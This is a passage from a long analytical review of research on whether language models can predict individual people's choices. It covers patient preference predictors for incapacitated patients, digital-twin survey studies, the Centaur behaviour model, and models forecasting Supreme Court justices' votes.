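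Relatives are often wrong about whether a patient would accept a treatment. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in studies with hypothetical cases, surrogates predict a loved one's choice correctly 54–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Discussing the patient's preferences beforehand doesn't improve their predictions, nor do exercises meant to clarify the patient's values, and doctors are less accurate than relatives.

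The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would use a large survey to link people's treatment preferences with facts such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would ignore the patient's own reasons, treating a woman in a coma as a typical woman of her age.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to meet this objection by proposing to fine-tune a language model on the patient's own emails, blog posts, social media, medical records and, where possible, answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. Doctors and relatives could question this "digital psychological twin", which would predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure the patient would be, and how much the patient would want relatives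 to be involved. The builders could give medical records more influence than shopping history by training the model on them more times. Nobody had built such a system when the paper was written.

### Is a personal predictor unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the proposal for a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) fails whatever the patient has written. If the patient's writings contain direct evidence of what they would want, relatives and doctors would do better to read that evidence themselves. If the writings contain no such evidence, the model has to fall back on general patterns from its original training, which makes it a population predictor, though it may sound like the patient.

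Marchegiani imagines Alice, who will be completely paralysed if she survives a car crash. A month earlier, she told a close friend in a long, thoughtful exchange that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and dependent on a machine. A fine-tuned model might correctly report that Alice wouldn't want life support. But fine-tuning discards the date, the listener and the tone, so a joke and a considered statement look much the same. In another version, Alice spent most of her life in a church that taught that withdrawing life support is a sin. She recently confided her doubts to a friend but still repeats the old view to her family. Marchegiani expects the model to favour the old view because it occurs far more often.

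Marchegiani's alternative is a search program that would find relevant statements in the patient's own words, sort them for and against the treatment, and attach the date and source of each. Relatives and doctors would then weigh them. A drawback is that the program might expose a private message that Alice never meant her family to see.

The dilemma leaves out the case in which a person's writings contain nothing decisive but many small clues, such as how she coped with a broken leg or what she admired in an ailing aunt. No single clue would be worth quoting to a doctor, but together they might support a good prediction. Marchegiani counts only direct expressions of the patient's beliefs and values as relevant, which would exclude most of what people infer about one another. Yet even the sample results for the proposed search program include a shaky inference, since they list Alice's organ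 donor registration as evidence against life support.

Marchegiani's argument about checking is stronger. Nobody can yet reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to particular messages, so a doctor can't tell a prediction based on Alice's clues from one based on what people generally say. Starke and Jox had raised a similar worry in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), that a model might give the most common view in its original training data when the patient held the opposite one.

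Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) published a long defence, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a month before Marchegiani's article. They treat the worry about common views as a technical problem, because the choice of fine-tuning method affects how strongly the patient's data influence the model. They also deny that a predictor needs to understand anyone's reasons. They argue that it helps to know that Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. Where reasons do matter, the model could offer some for relatives to assess, for example by pointing to an email in which the patient reacted to a stroke that had left a friend's father unable to communicate.

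The point about Grandpa is fair if his case is the one he had in mind. If he has a 30% chance of recovery but will lose his sight, his family needs to know what the 25% was meant to protect. The emailed reason is also useful, mainly because relatives can read the email, as Marchegiani recommends.

In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead defend predictors as a way to help decide what is in a patient's best interests. A prediction would then be one piece of evidence about the patient's welfare, and it would matter less whether the model had followed the patient's reasoning.

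### What the tests have measured

No published test seems to have compared a personal predictor with the treatment choices of real patients who had lost the capacity to decide. Existing tests used survey answers, volunteers or simulated patients. Earp and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reports that no hospital had adopted any kind of preference predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal.

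The largest is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, who include one of the critics just mentioned. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used what a health record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. This is good evidence that statistical models can predict answers to a survey question as well as relatives can. But the models did not learn from anyone's writings. Meier and colleagues' results, from the same survey programme, also suggest that some of the answers rested on false beliefs about resuscitation.

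*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a personal agent. Fifteen people in four workshops told a system based on GPT-4o about their goals, the activities they valued and the pain or cost they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. For each one, they chose whether they would want resuscitation, saw the agent's recommendation and said whether they agreed. The agent received their comments before the next round.

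The National University of Singapore reports on the web page for its own predictor project that people agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. This figure measures agreement after people had read the agent's advice. In nine of the 65 cases, the person had first chosen the opposite. The agent matched people's original choices in only 56 cases, or 75%.

Even 75% is less impressive than it looks, because a much simpler method would have done almost as well. The paper lists every choice, and an agent that knew nothing about anyone would have matched 53 of the 75 by recommending resuscitation for everybody in the first two situations and for nobody in the last three. With all the personal information, the agent made at most three more matches than this rule would have. However, whoever picked the rule would need to know the most popular answers in advance, and 15 people are too few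 to support a firm conclusion.

The nine reversals are hard to interpret. The agent's explanation may have reminded people of something they cared about, in which case the second answer was the better one. They may instead have given up their own view because the agent's argument was fluent. Sim and colleagues took the reversals as a sign that the participants and the agent influenced each other. Nine of the 15 participants also revised at least one of their stated preferences during the workshop, though some did so to steer the agent. An unconscious patient can neither correct a predictor nor be persuaded by it, so success in a workshop is weak evidence that a predictor would work in a hospital.

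*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026) tested GPT-4 on 50 simulated patients, generated from the survey choices of people who had had cancer. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues write in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) that earlier work showed about 70% accuracy on average choices, and that whether AI can predict individual differences is an open question.

A direct test would be difficult because most patients who need a surrogate leave no record of what they would have decided, and many die. Some recover, but Earp and colleagues point out that the illness may have changed what they want, which is Paul's problem again, so their later answer may differ from the one they would have given before. Earp and colleagues suggest recording the preferences of people who are likely to lose capacity soon, then checking the predictions against those preferences, and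 again after recovery where possible. This would provide much better evidence than any of the existing tests.

### Do relatives know any better?

Critics say that a language model has only a fixed record of the patient and none of the patient's experience. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also rely on "static memories" of old conversations, and remember far less than a computer can store. Even a wife of forty years has no direct access to her husband's experience, and if his illness is new to him, it is new to her as well.

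If the concern is accuracy, it would be inconsistent to reject a model because it lacks the patient's experience and then trust a relative who also lacks it and is wrong a third of the time. Howard and colleagues note that even someone who has known a patient for decades may not know how the patient would weigh a treatment's benefits against its burdens. Relatives also bring their own views. Five of the 26 experienced surrogates Howard and colleagues interviewed said they wouldn't use a predictor because they based decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seem to affect what they recommend for patients who have it.

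The studies of accuracy may be unfair to relatives, though, because they present a short hypothetical case to which most of what a relative knows is irrelevant. At a real bedside, a daughter may recognise that her father's remark about pulling the plug was a joke he made about everything, or that a certain grimace means he is frightened and not in pain. Facts like these never reach a file. Nobody has shown that knowing them makes relatives more accurate in practice, but the existing studies could hardly have detected such an effect.

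Relatives and models also make different kinds of mistakes. One son projects his religious faith onto his mother, and another projects his fear of hospitals, so across many families some of the errors will cancel out. If hospitals all used predictors built on one language model, any bias in that model could skew predictions for thousands of patients in the same direction. And a doctor can ask a son why he thinks his mother would refuse treatment, then ask his sister whether that is true.

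The comparison with relatives shows only that a predictor could give a useful second opinion. A relative who guesses correctly two times in three may not understand how the patient reasons, and the same is true of a model that does equally well. Many patients would still accept such a model's help. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of 1,169 people in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, in which 79% wanted a predictor to play a part if they were ever incapacitated.

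Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, think the effort would be better spent helping people write down their wishes while they still can. A written directive is better evidence than an inference from someone's emails. It also has a different standing, because the patient has made a decision, which is more than revealing a preference. A healthy person who writes a directive still has to guess what the illness will be like, as a relative or a model would, but the guess is the patient's own and the patient has chosen to be bound by it.

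## How closely do language models match the particular person they copy?

Researchers can check a prediction about a healthy volunteer by asking the volunteer, which they can't do with an unconscious patient. In the largest tests of digital twins, more than a thousand people provide information about themselves, a language model answers new questions as each of them, and researchers compare its answers with the people's own. The twins often look accurate, but sometimes a model given no information about the individual looks almost as accurate.

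### Dividing accuracy by consistency

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults. Each spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life, family and views on society. They then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances), filled in a personality questionnaire and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

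The researchers built each twin by putting a person's interview transcript, survey answers or both into the prompt and telling the model to answer as that person. They withheld the answer the model had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

The table shows results from the November 2026 version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5. The first column of figures is the share of answers matched on the 150 remaining survey questions. The second divides that share by 79.5%, the rate at which people matched their own answers two weeks later.

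| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

This division is reasonable, since a model can hardly predict an answer that the person would not repeat. The team that built Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions, reports its results the same way. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the twins' accuracy as 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the human benchmark. This implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time (71.7 / 0.877).

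A model can match a person's answers more often than the person does when asked again, so 87.7% doesn't mean that the twin is seven-eighths of a perfect copy. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time and, at random, the opposite answer the other 10%. Their answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the official who interviewed applicants twice. A model that always gave their usual answer would be right 90% of the time, which is about 110% of the 82% benchmark. Goldberg's formulas beat inconsistent clinicians for much the same reason.

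The bottom of the scale is also misleading, because giving everyone the most common answer in Park and colleagues' survey would score 75% of the benchmark without any information about individuals. The twins given demographic facts scored barely higher. The twins given both interviews and survey answers matched 12 percentage points more of the answers than the twins given demographics, so this extra information clearly helped.

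Much of this gain came from a small part of the material. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained a direct answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who said they were a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. A model could sensibly make that inference, but the participant didn't need to, because they already knew whether they had a supervisor.

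Decision trees, which have no grasp of language, did about as well on the same survey. The researchers trained them on other participants' answers to each question, then used them to predict a new person's answer from that person's demographics and other survey answers. The trees matched 72.6% of answers, against 72.8% for the best prompted twins. The trees had an advantage, since the twins had never seen other people's answers to the questions, but this result shows that statistical associations between answers are enough to reach this accuracy.

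Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Nearly the same accuracy without the personal record

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and sharing news articles. Their main twins used GPT-4.1, with a person's answers to the original 500 questions in the prompt. Most of the new questions had little to do with the original ones.

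They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers across all participants.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
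|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model a person's full record raised its accuracy by only 0.002 over giving it demographic facts alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. A model given no information about the person scored only 0.014 lower.

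Average accuracy can be high because most people's answers are near the middle. Suppose a third of people answer 3 on the seven-point scale, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5. A program that predicts 4 for everyone is off by two-thirds of a point on average and scores 0.89. A program that predicts 3, 4 or 5 at random produces the right mix of answers but scores only 0.85, because it gives many of them to the wrong people. A model can therefore score higher by predicting the average answer for everyone than by reproducing how much people differ.

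Correlation across people measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this differs from accuracy with two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, so both pairs are equally accurate, but only the second pair's answers are in the right order.

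The full record did improve the order, though a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people. Correlation also misses some errors, since twins that were all exactly two points too high would still score a perfect 1. A test of whether a twin has copied someone needs both measures, each compared with the model's result when it has no information about the person.

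The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin with the full record differed from its own person by an average of 0.252, from a model with no information by 0.175, and from a twin with demographics by 0.132. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data, but the highest correlation they found with any setup was 0.232.

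Park and colleagues repeated part of this comparison with their newer twins. Twins given only demographics agreed with a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, and with the person 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the uninformed model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. On that survey, at least, rich personal data made the twins' answers less generic and closer to the person's.

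The difference between the studies probably has more to do with their questions than with the newer model. Someone's confidence in one public institution is a good clue to their confidence in another, and the General Social Survey asks about several. It is much harder to predict someone's opinion about a hiring algorithm from a personality test. The newer model probably matters less because an earlier version of Park and colleagues' work, which used GPT-4o, already had good results. Wang and colleagues report that its twins reached 86% of people's own consistency when built from interviews and surveys, compared with 74% when built from demographics alone. The scoring matters as well, because measuring distance gives partial credit for safe answers in the middle of the scale.

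### When more personal data helps

The German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed the same households for decades about work, money, health and family. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, used its 2023 answers to build twins of 500 people, then tested them on 183 questions they had held back. In one setup, Qwen 3 scored about 65% with no information about the person, 70.6% with 38 demographic facts, and 76.2% with all 766 answers. The correlation across people rose from 0.265 with demographics to 0.504 with all the answers. The best correlation in any setup was 0.590, three times what Peng and colleagues had found.

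These twins did learn about individuals. The gain was largest on questions where the uninformed model did badly, which tend to be those where a person's answer isn't obvious. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the panel contains more information about the individual per question than Twin-2K-500. But they chose the held-back questions at random from the same survey. About two-thirds concerned migration, housing, work or money, and only 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A model that knows someone's rent, job and country of birth can infer a lot about their other circumstances, but that is little evidence that it knows how they would decide anything.

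The researchers also found that a summary can lose important detail. One woman was asked whether she reacts with annoyance when others take her attention away, and chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. The summary recorded only that she does not react with annoyance, which could equally describe someone who chose the second-lowest option. When the twins had all the available data, they were more accurate with the original questions and answers than with a summary, whichever model the researchers used.

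Past judgments of the same kind seem to help as well. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) studied 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. Each digital twin, a language model given one smoker's profile and seven of their ratings, predicted the other three on five-point scales. The best twins were exactly right 45–49% of the time, depending on what people were rating. Models without the person's past ratings were exactly right at most 39% of the time.

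This record is closer to Pettifer's files than any opinion survey is, because it consists of one person's verdicts on similar cases. However, some people rate everything highly and others are hard to please. The comparison did not include a rule that repeats each person's usual rating, so part of the twins' advantage could come from picking up how high each person's ratings tend to be. An imitator of Pettifer could similarly gain accuracy by learning how often she says yes.

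Writing that happens to be available is less useful. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and in several cases the models did as well or better without them. Longer extracts didn't reliably help either.

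GPT-4's scores for openness to experience were off by an average of 0.50 on a five-point scale, better than the 0.68 that the researchers got by drawing scores at random from a large population. But the average again hid a large difference between people. The error was about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest openness, compared with 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. The model was mostly treating people as open-minded, which most of them were. The models tested were old (the three besides GPT-4 had only 7 or 8 billion parameters), so the size of the errors may be out of date. Checking unusual people separately is still a good test, because an imitator is most useful when the person's answer differs from the one anybody would give.

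### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Wang and colleagues asked whether twins could replace some of the people in an experiment. They used the published Twin-2K-500 twins, which run on GPT-4.1-mini, to repeat 12 well-known behavioural experiments. Each experiment measures the difference between people's average answers under two conditions, such as two descriptions of the same choice.

In the framing experiment, changing the description shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.94, so the average effects were similar. Wang and colleagues also checked whether, within each condition, people who answered unusually high had twins that did too. The correlation was 0.003. Shuffling the twins among the participants in each condition would have left the average effect exactly the same and lost hardly any information about individuals.

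The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. So reproducing a typical human response, such as a common bias, doesn't guarantee that twins can predict how individuals differ, or vice versa.

There is a simple way to see how little a correlation of 0.260 is worth. Suppose a researcher planned to recruit N people but found only n, and wants twins to make up for the rest. Even with an unlimited supply of twins, the correlation ρ has to satisfy

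ρ² > 1 − n/N

For twins to replace 10% of a study's participants without making the result less precise, ρ must be above √0.1, or about 0.32. None of the 12 experiments reached that value.

Wang and colleagues then tested newer models on an easier subject. Democrats and Republicans had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them, so knowing a person's party should help predict their answers. GPT-5.4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.222 with individuals' answers, up from 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini, and its error in the average gaps between the parties fell by almost half. Qwen 3.8 also predicted the averages better than Qwen 3.5 but predicted individuals slightly worse (0.187 against 0.195), so a model that predicts people in general better doesn't always predict a particular person better.

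Park and colleagues' twins failed most clearly at predicting choices with money at stake. The participants played five games in which they decided how much to share, whether to trust a stranger and whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins given demographics were off by 0.27 on average, and the twins given interviews and surveys were off by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for every participant would have been off by 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

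The twins stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money, however much information they were given about the person. This fits evidence that language models predict people will be more rational than they are. Fine-tuning on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but mainly because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when there is something to gain. If so, this is a problem for the replicas of executives, which draw mostly on interviews and speeches. Pettifer's files are stronger here because they record what she did.

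### Centaur and the dispute over cognition

Marcel Binz and his colleagues built Centaur, a language model, to predict human behaviour in general. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on a collection called Psych-101. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the collection contains more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, all written out as text.

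In one of these experiments, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens. The text explains the task, then describes each tree, the key the person pressed and the resulting points. Centaur uses all the text before a given choice to assign a probability to each key. Because that text includes the person's earlier choices, Centaur can adjust to an individual during an experiment. It also works for people who were not in its training data, and it predicted choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

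Researchers disagree about what this success means. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that Centaur's builders first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, then toned down the claim in the published version. Pirolli thinks Centaur is heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not, and that Centaur's builders have not defended their assumption that similar behaviour is enough. Hoffman made nearly the same point about his own formulas in 1960.

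O'Grady (2025) reported that Centaur could recall far more digits than a person can and gave superhumanly fast reaction times. This is good evidence against process fidelity, because limits on memory and speed affect how people make many kinds of decisions. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur's builders did not test it severely enough to show whether it reproduces the effects that matter most to psychological theory, and that even a model that passed such tests might explain nothing.

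Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions at all. They took the four tasks on which it matched people best and made three altered versions of the text. The first removed the instructions, the second replaced them with an order to always answer J, and the third kept only the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

Centaur did best with the original text, so the instructions had some effect. But it still beat the psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two of the four when it had only the key presses. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

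The result with only the key presses is the most telling, because no one could reason about a garden from a string of letters. The false instruction is a weaker test. A person who obeyed it would press J every time, but the text showed someone pressing other keys, so a good predictor should predict that they will keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur's behaviour is therefore reasonable if it is meant to predict a participant, though it would be a failure if Centaur were meant to act as one.

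Centaur's builders do not seem to have published a formal reply to the criticism, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not responded to questions about it before publication. The best case for Centaur comes from how its builders used it. In one experiment, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and an existing theory did not, and used those cases to improve the theory. The improved version, which combined several shortcuts, explained people's choices better than a weighted sum. Used this way, Centaur shows researchers how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and the explanation comes from a separate model that people can read.

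Musslick (2025) discusses using such models as stand-ins for participants when researchers design experiments, and compares the potential benefit to that of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without following the steps by which it folds, but is still extremely useful to biologists. A model of human decisions could likewise be useful to researchers without reproducing how people reason.

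Peng and colleagues tried building twins with Centaur instead of GPT-4.1, and the twins did worse, though the researchers caution that Centaur's older base model or the format of their questions may have been responsible. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, Binz and colleagues later used a larger collection called Psych-201 and found that the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant makes it less like people. They also found that giving a chat assistant a persona to play did not improve its predictions of individuals.

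### Carrying a person's habits into a new task

If a model has learned something general about how a person decides, it should help predict that person's choices in a task where they haven't been observed. Researchers have tested this with small neural networks. In one experiment, 98 people played two games, one that took two choices in a row to reach a reward and another that took three. One network compressed a person's choices in the first game into two numbers. A second network used those numbers to set up a model of how the same person would play the other game.

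The researchers trained the networks on 68 people and tested them on 20 others. For those 20, the method predicted choices in the second game better than a standard psychological model of learning fitted to each person's choices in the first game. The researchers also swapped the two numbers between people, so that a model set up for one person predicted another person's choices. The predictions got worse, so the two numbers contained something specific to the individual.

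In another experiment, 60 people identified noisy images of handwritten digits, sometimes quickly and sometimes carefully. One participant was unusually bad at recognising the digit 1. A model given only this person's quick answers correctly predicted the same weakness in their careful ones.

This is better evidence of individual learning than a high accuracy score, but the tasks were very similar. A two-step game and a three-step game have much more in common than a decision about a burst pipe and one about a doctor's note. It is also unclear what the two numbers represent. They were correlated, so they do not correspond neatly to separate traits such as patience or willingness to explore.

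The water department could use the same swap by training a second imitator on the files of another official who handled similar requests, then having both imitators predict decisions of Pettifer's that neither was trained on. If the colleague's imitator predicted her decisions as well as her own did, the department would have a model of the job and not of Pettifer. If her own did clearly better, it would have learned something specific to her, though that might be only how often she says yes. To check, the department could take requests on which the two officials would disagree and test whether her imitator correctly predicts which ones she would grant.

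## Does training on a person's written reasons teach a model how they reason?

About a third of Pettifer's files contain a line or two of explanation, and the water department might hope that an imitator trained on those lines would learn her reasoning as well as her answers. Judges make a better test because they publish long explanations of their decisions. Most of the research concerns the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices review the decisions of lower courts. Each justice votes to affirm a decision, which leaves it standing, or to reverse it. A justice in the majority usually writes an opinion giving the Court's reasons, and justices who disagree can write dissents.

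Models can predict these votes fairly well and can write convincingly like a judge. It is much less clear that any of them has learned how a particular judge reasons, and the published reasons may not reliably show how the judge reasoned.

### Predicting votes without reading the reasons

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, fine-tuned an open language model with 70 billion parameters on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 through 2023 terms to predict each justice's vote. The model received information from the lower court's decision, the lawyers' briefs and the oral argument, where the justices question the lawyers. This material did not include the justices' opinions, so the model was trained on their votes but not their published reasons.

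The table shows how it did on the term that began in October 2024, which Stiglitz kept out of the training data. The human forecasts come from FantasySCOTUS, a website that collects people's predictions.

| Method | Votes predicted | Cases predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Guessing "reverse" every time | 65% | 73% |
| Human forecasters | 81% | 76% |

Always guessing "reverse" works quite well because the justices choose which cases to hear and tend to choose decisions they think may be wrong. The model beat this guess by five cases out of 56. The human forecasters had the advantage of reading commentary and could wait until just before the decision.

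The model's accuracy also varied by justice. It predicted 86% of the votes of Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, the two most liberal justices, but only 67% of Samuel Alito's. It predicted 74% of Brett Kavanaugh's votes, but Stiglitz's figures imply that Kavanaugh voted to reverse about three-quarters of the time, so guessing "reverse" in every case would have done about as well.

Some of the errors suggest that the model had learned which side a justice usually takes but not why. *Thompson v. United States* was about whether a law against making false statements to a federal agency also covers statements that are misleading but not false. The model predicted that Alito and Clarence Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they are usually sceptical of criminal defendants, but they voted to reverse it. Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the exact words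 of a statute may have mattered more in this case.

Stiglitz also trained a version of the model without the oral arguments. Its predictions were much worse for Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly changed for Alito, Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. A justice's questions are a clue to what the justice is thinking about, but the model's input also included how often each justice questioned each side and how hostile the questions were. The model could use these measures to predict a vote without learning the reason for it.

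General-purpose language models seem to have the same weakness. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued in the following term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices' votes reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the particular case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

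An older method did well without using the subject matter of the cases. *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2011) predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and all nine justices' votes in earlier cases. The method groups justices who tend to vote alike and cases that divide the justices in similar ways. If one group of justices had sided with the party bringing the appeal in 18 of 20 votes in similar cases, that grouping would give a member of the group about a 90% chance of doing so again. The method averages such estimates over many possible groupings.

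*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method that predicts one judge's vote from the other eight, without using the content of the case, was right for 83% of votes. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found it more accurate than legal experts and than algorithms that used the content of the cases. The comparison is unfair as a test of forecasting, since nobody knows the other eight votes in advance. Many decisions are also unanimous, as 23 were in Stiglitz's test term, and copying the other eight votes is always right in those cases. Because the method cannot tell a tax case from a murder case, it has clearly not learned any legal reasoning, so 83% accuracy is not evidence that a model has learned to reason about law.

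A case that every judge would decide the same way reveals very little about how one of them thinks, so cases where the judge makes a difference are more informative. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (2026) describes a model, tested on 13,937 decisions of UK employment tribunals, that can rely on the judge's identity more in some cases than in others. The model predicts outcomes rather than reasons, but it could help researchers choose which cases to study.

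### Giving the model a judge's legal philosophy

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to add some of a justice's reasoning. They used 14 questions about legal philosophy, such as whether judges should follow the text of a law or its purpose. For each question, a language model marked each of a justice's earlier opinions −1 for one side, +1 for the other, or 0 if the answer was unclear. The justice's profile was the average of the nonzero marks on each question. For example, a justice who favoured the text in eight opinions and the purpose in two would score (−8 + 2) / 10 = −0.6 on that question.

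Ten language models then received the facts of a case, a yes-or-no legal question and the profile of an unnamed justice, and predicted that justice's answer. Each of the 110 test cases had one majority opinion and one dissent, and the models predicted the answers of the justices who wrote them. Without a profile, a model could not tell the two justices apart. It predicted the same answer for both and was right about exactly one, so it scored 50%. With profiles, the models averaged 62%, and the best reached 71%.

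The profiles therefore contain something useful about individual justices. But Zheng and colleagues measured whether the models predicted a justice's answer, not whether they used the justice's reasoning to reach it. Even without a profile, the models chose the majority's answer 91% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues attribute mostly to recall. A model that has memorized which side won only has to predict whether the justice in the profile was on that side. The models often failed to do this for dissenters, predicting only 41% of their answers correctly, compared with 83% of majority authors' answers.

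The profiles may also be partly an indirect description of a justice's politics. One of the 14 questions asks whether the law should favour limited government and traditional values or an active government and progressive change. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, the profiles still improved accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the full version. They concluded that the other 13 questions provide information of their own. But several of those questions concern equality, individual rights and government power, on which liberal and conservative justices often differ, so removing one question doesn't remove politics from the profile.

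A stronger test would swap the profiles of two justices who have similar politics but read statutes differently. If the models were using the philosophy in the profiles, their predictions should change in cases that depend on the wording of a statute and stay much the same in other cases. Zheng and colleagues suggest testing altered profiles and unfamiliar cases in future work.

An opinion's philosophy is also hard to identify. Three annotators with legal training labelled the opinions in the test cases, and any two of them agreed on only 69% of the labels. On the question about equality, they agreed on 51%. The language models agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, which suggests that the models label opinions reasonably well, but the profiles are still uncertain where the opinions are ambiguous.

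### Writing and asking questions like a judge

Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026), in *JudgeMeNot*, trained models on individual judges' Hebrew writing. They first trained a model to continue the text of a judge's decisions, then trained it on synthetic instructions and responses made from those decisions. The model's text was closer to the judge's own in vocabulary, style and meaning than text from the alternatives they tried. They report that it was indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges.

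These all measure wording, including the one intended to measure meaning. "The delay was unreasonable, so the claim fails" and "The delay was not unreasonable, so the claim succeeds" are about the same subject and share most of their words, but they reach opposite results. Text can also sound right and reach the right result without reflecting how the judge reached it.

A judge's questions are closer to the process of deciding than a finished opinion is, because they show what the judge still wants to know. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help lawyers rehearse by asking questions as a particular Supreme Court justice would. The models received the facts, the legal question and the argument so far, and some could also search the case documents and look up the justice's voting history.

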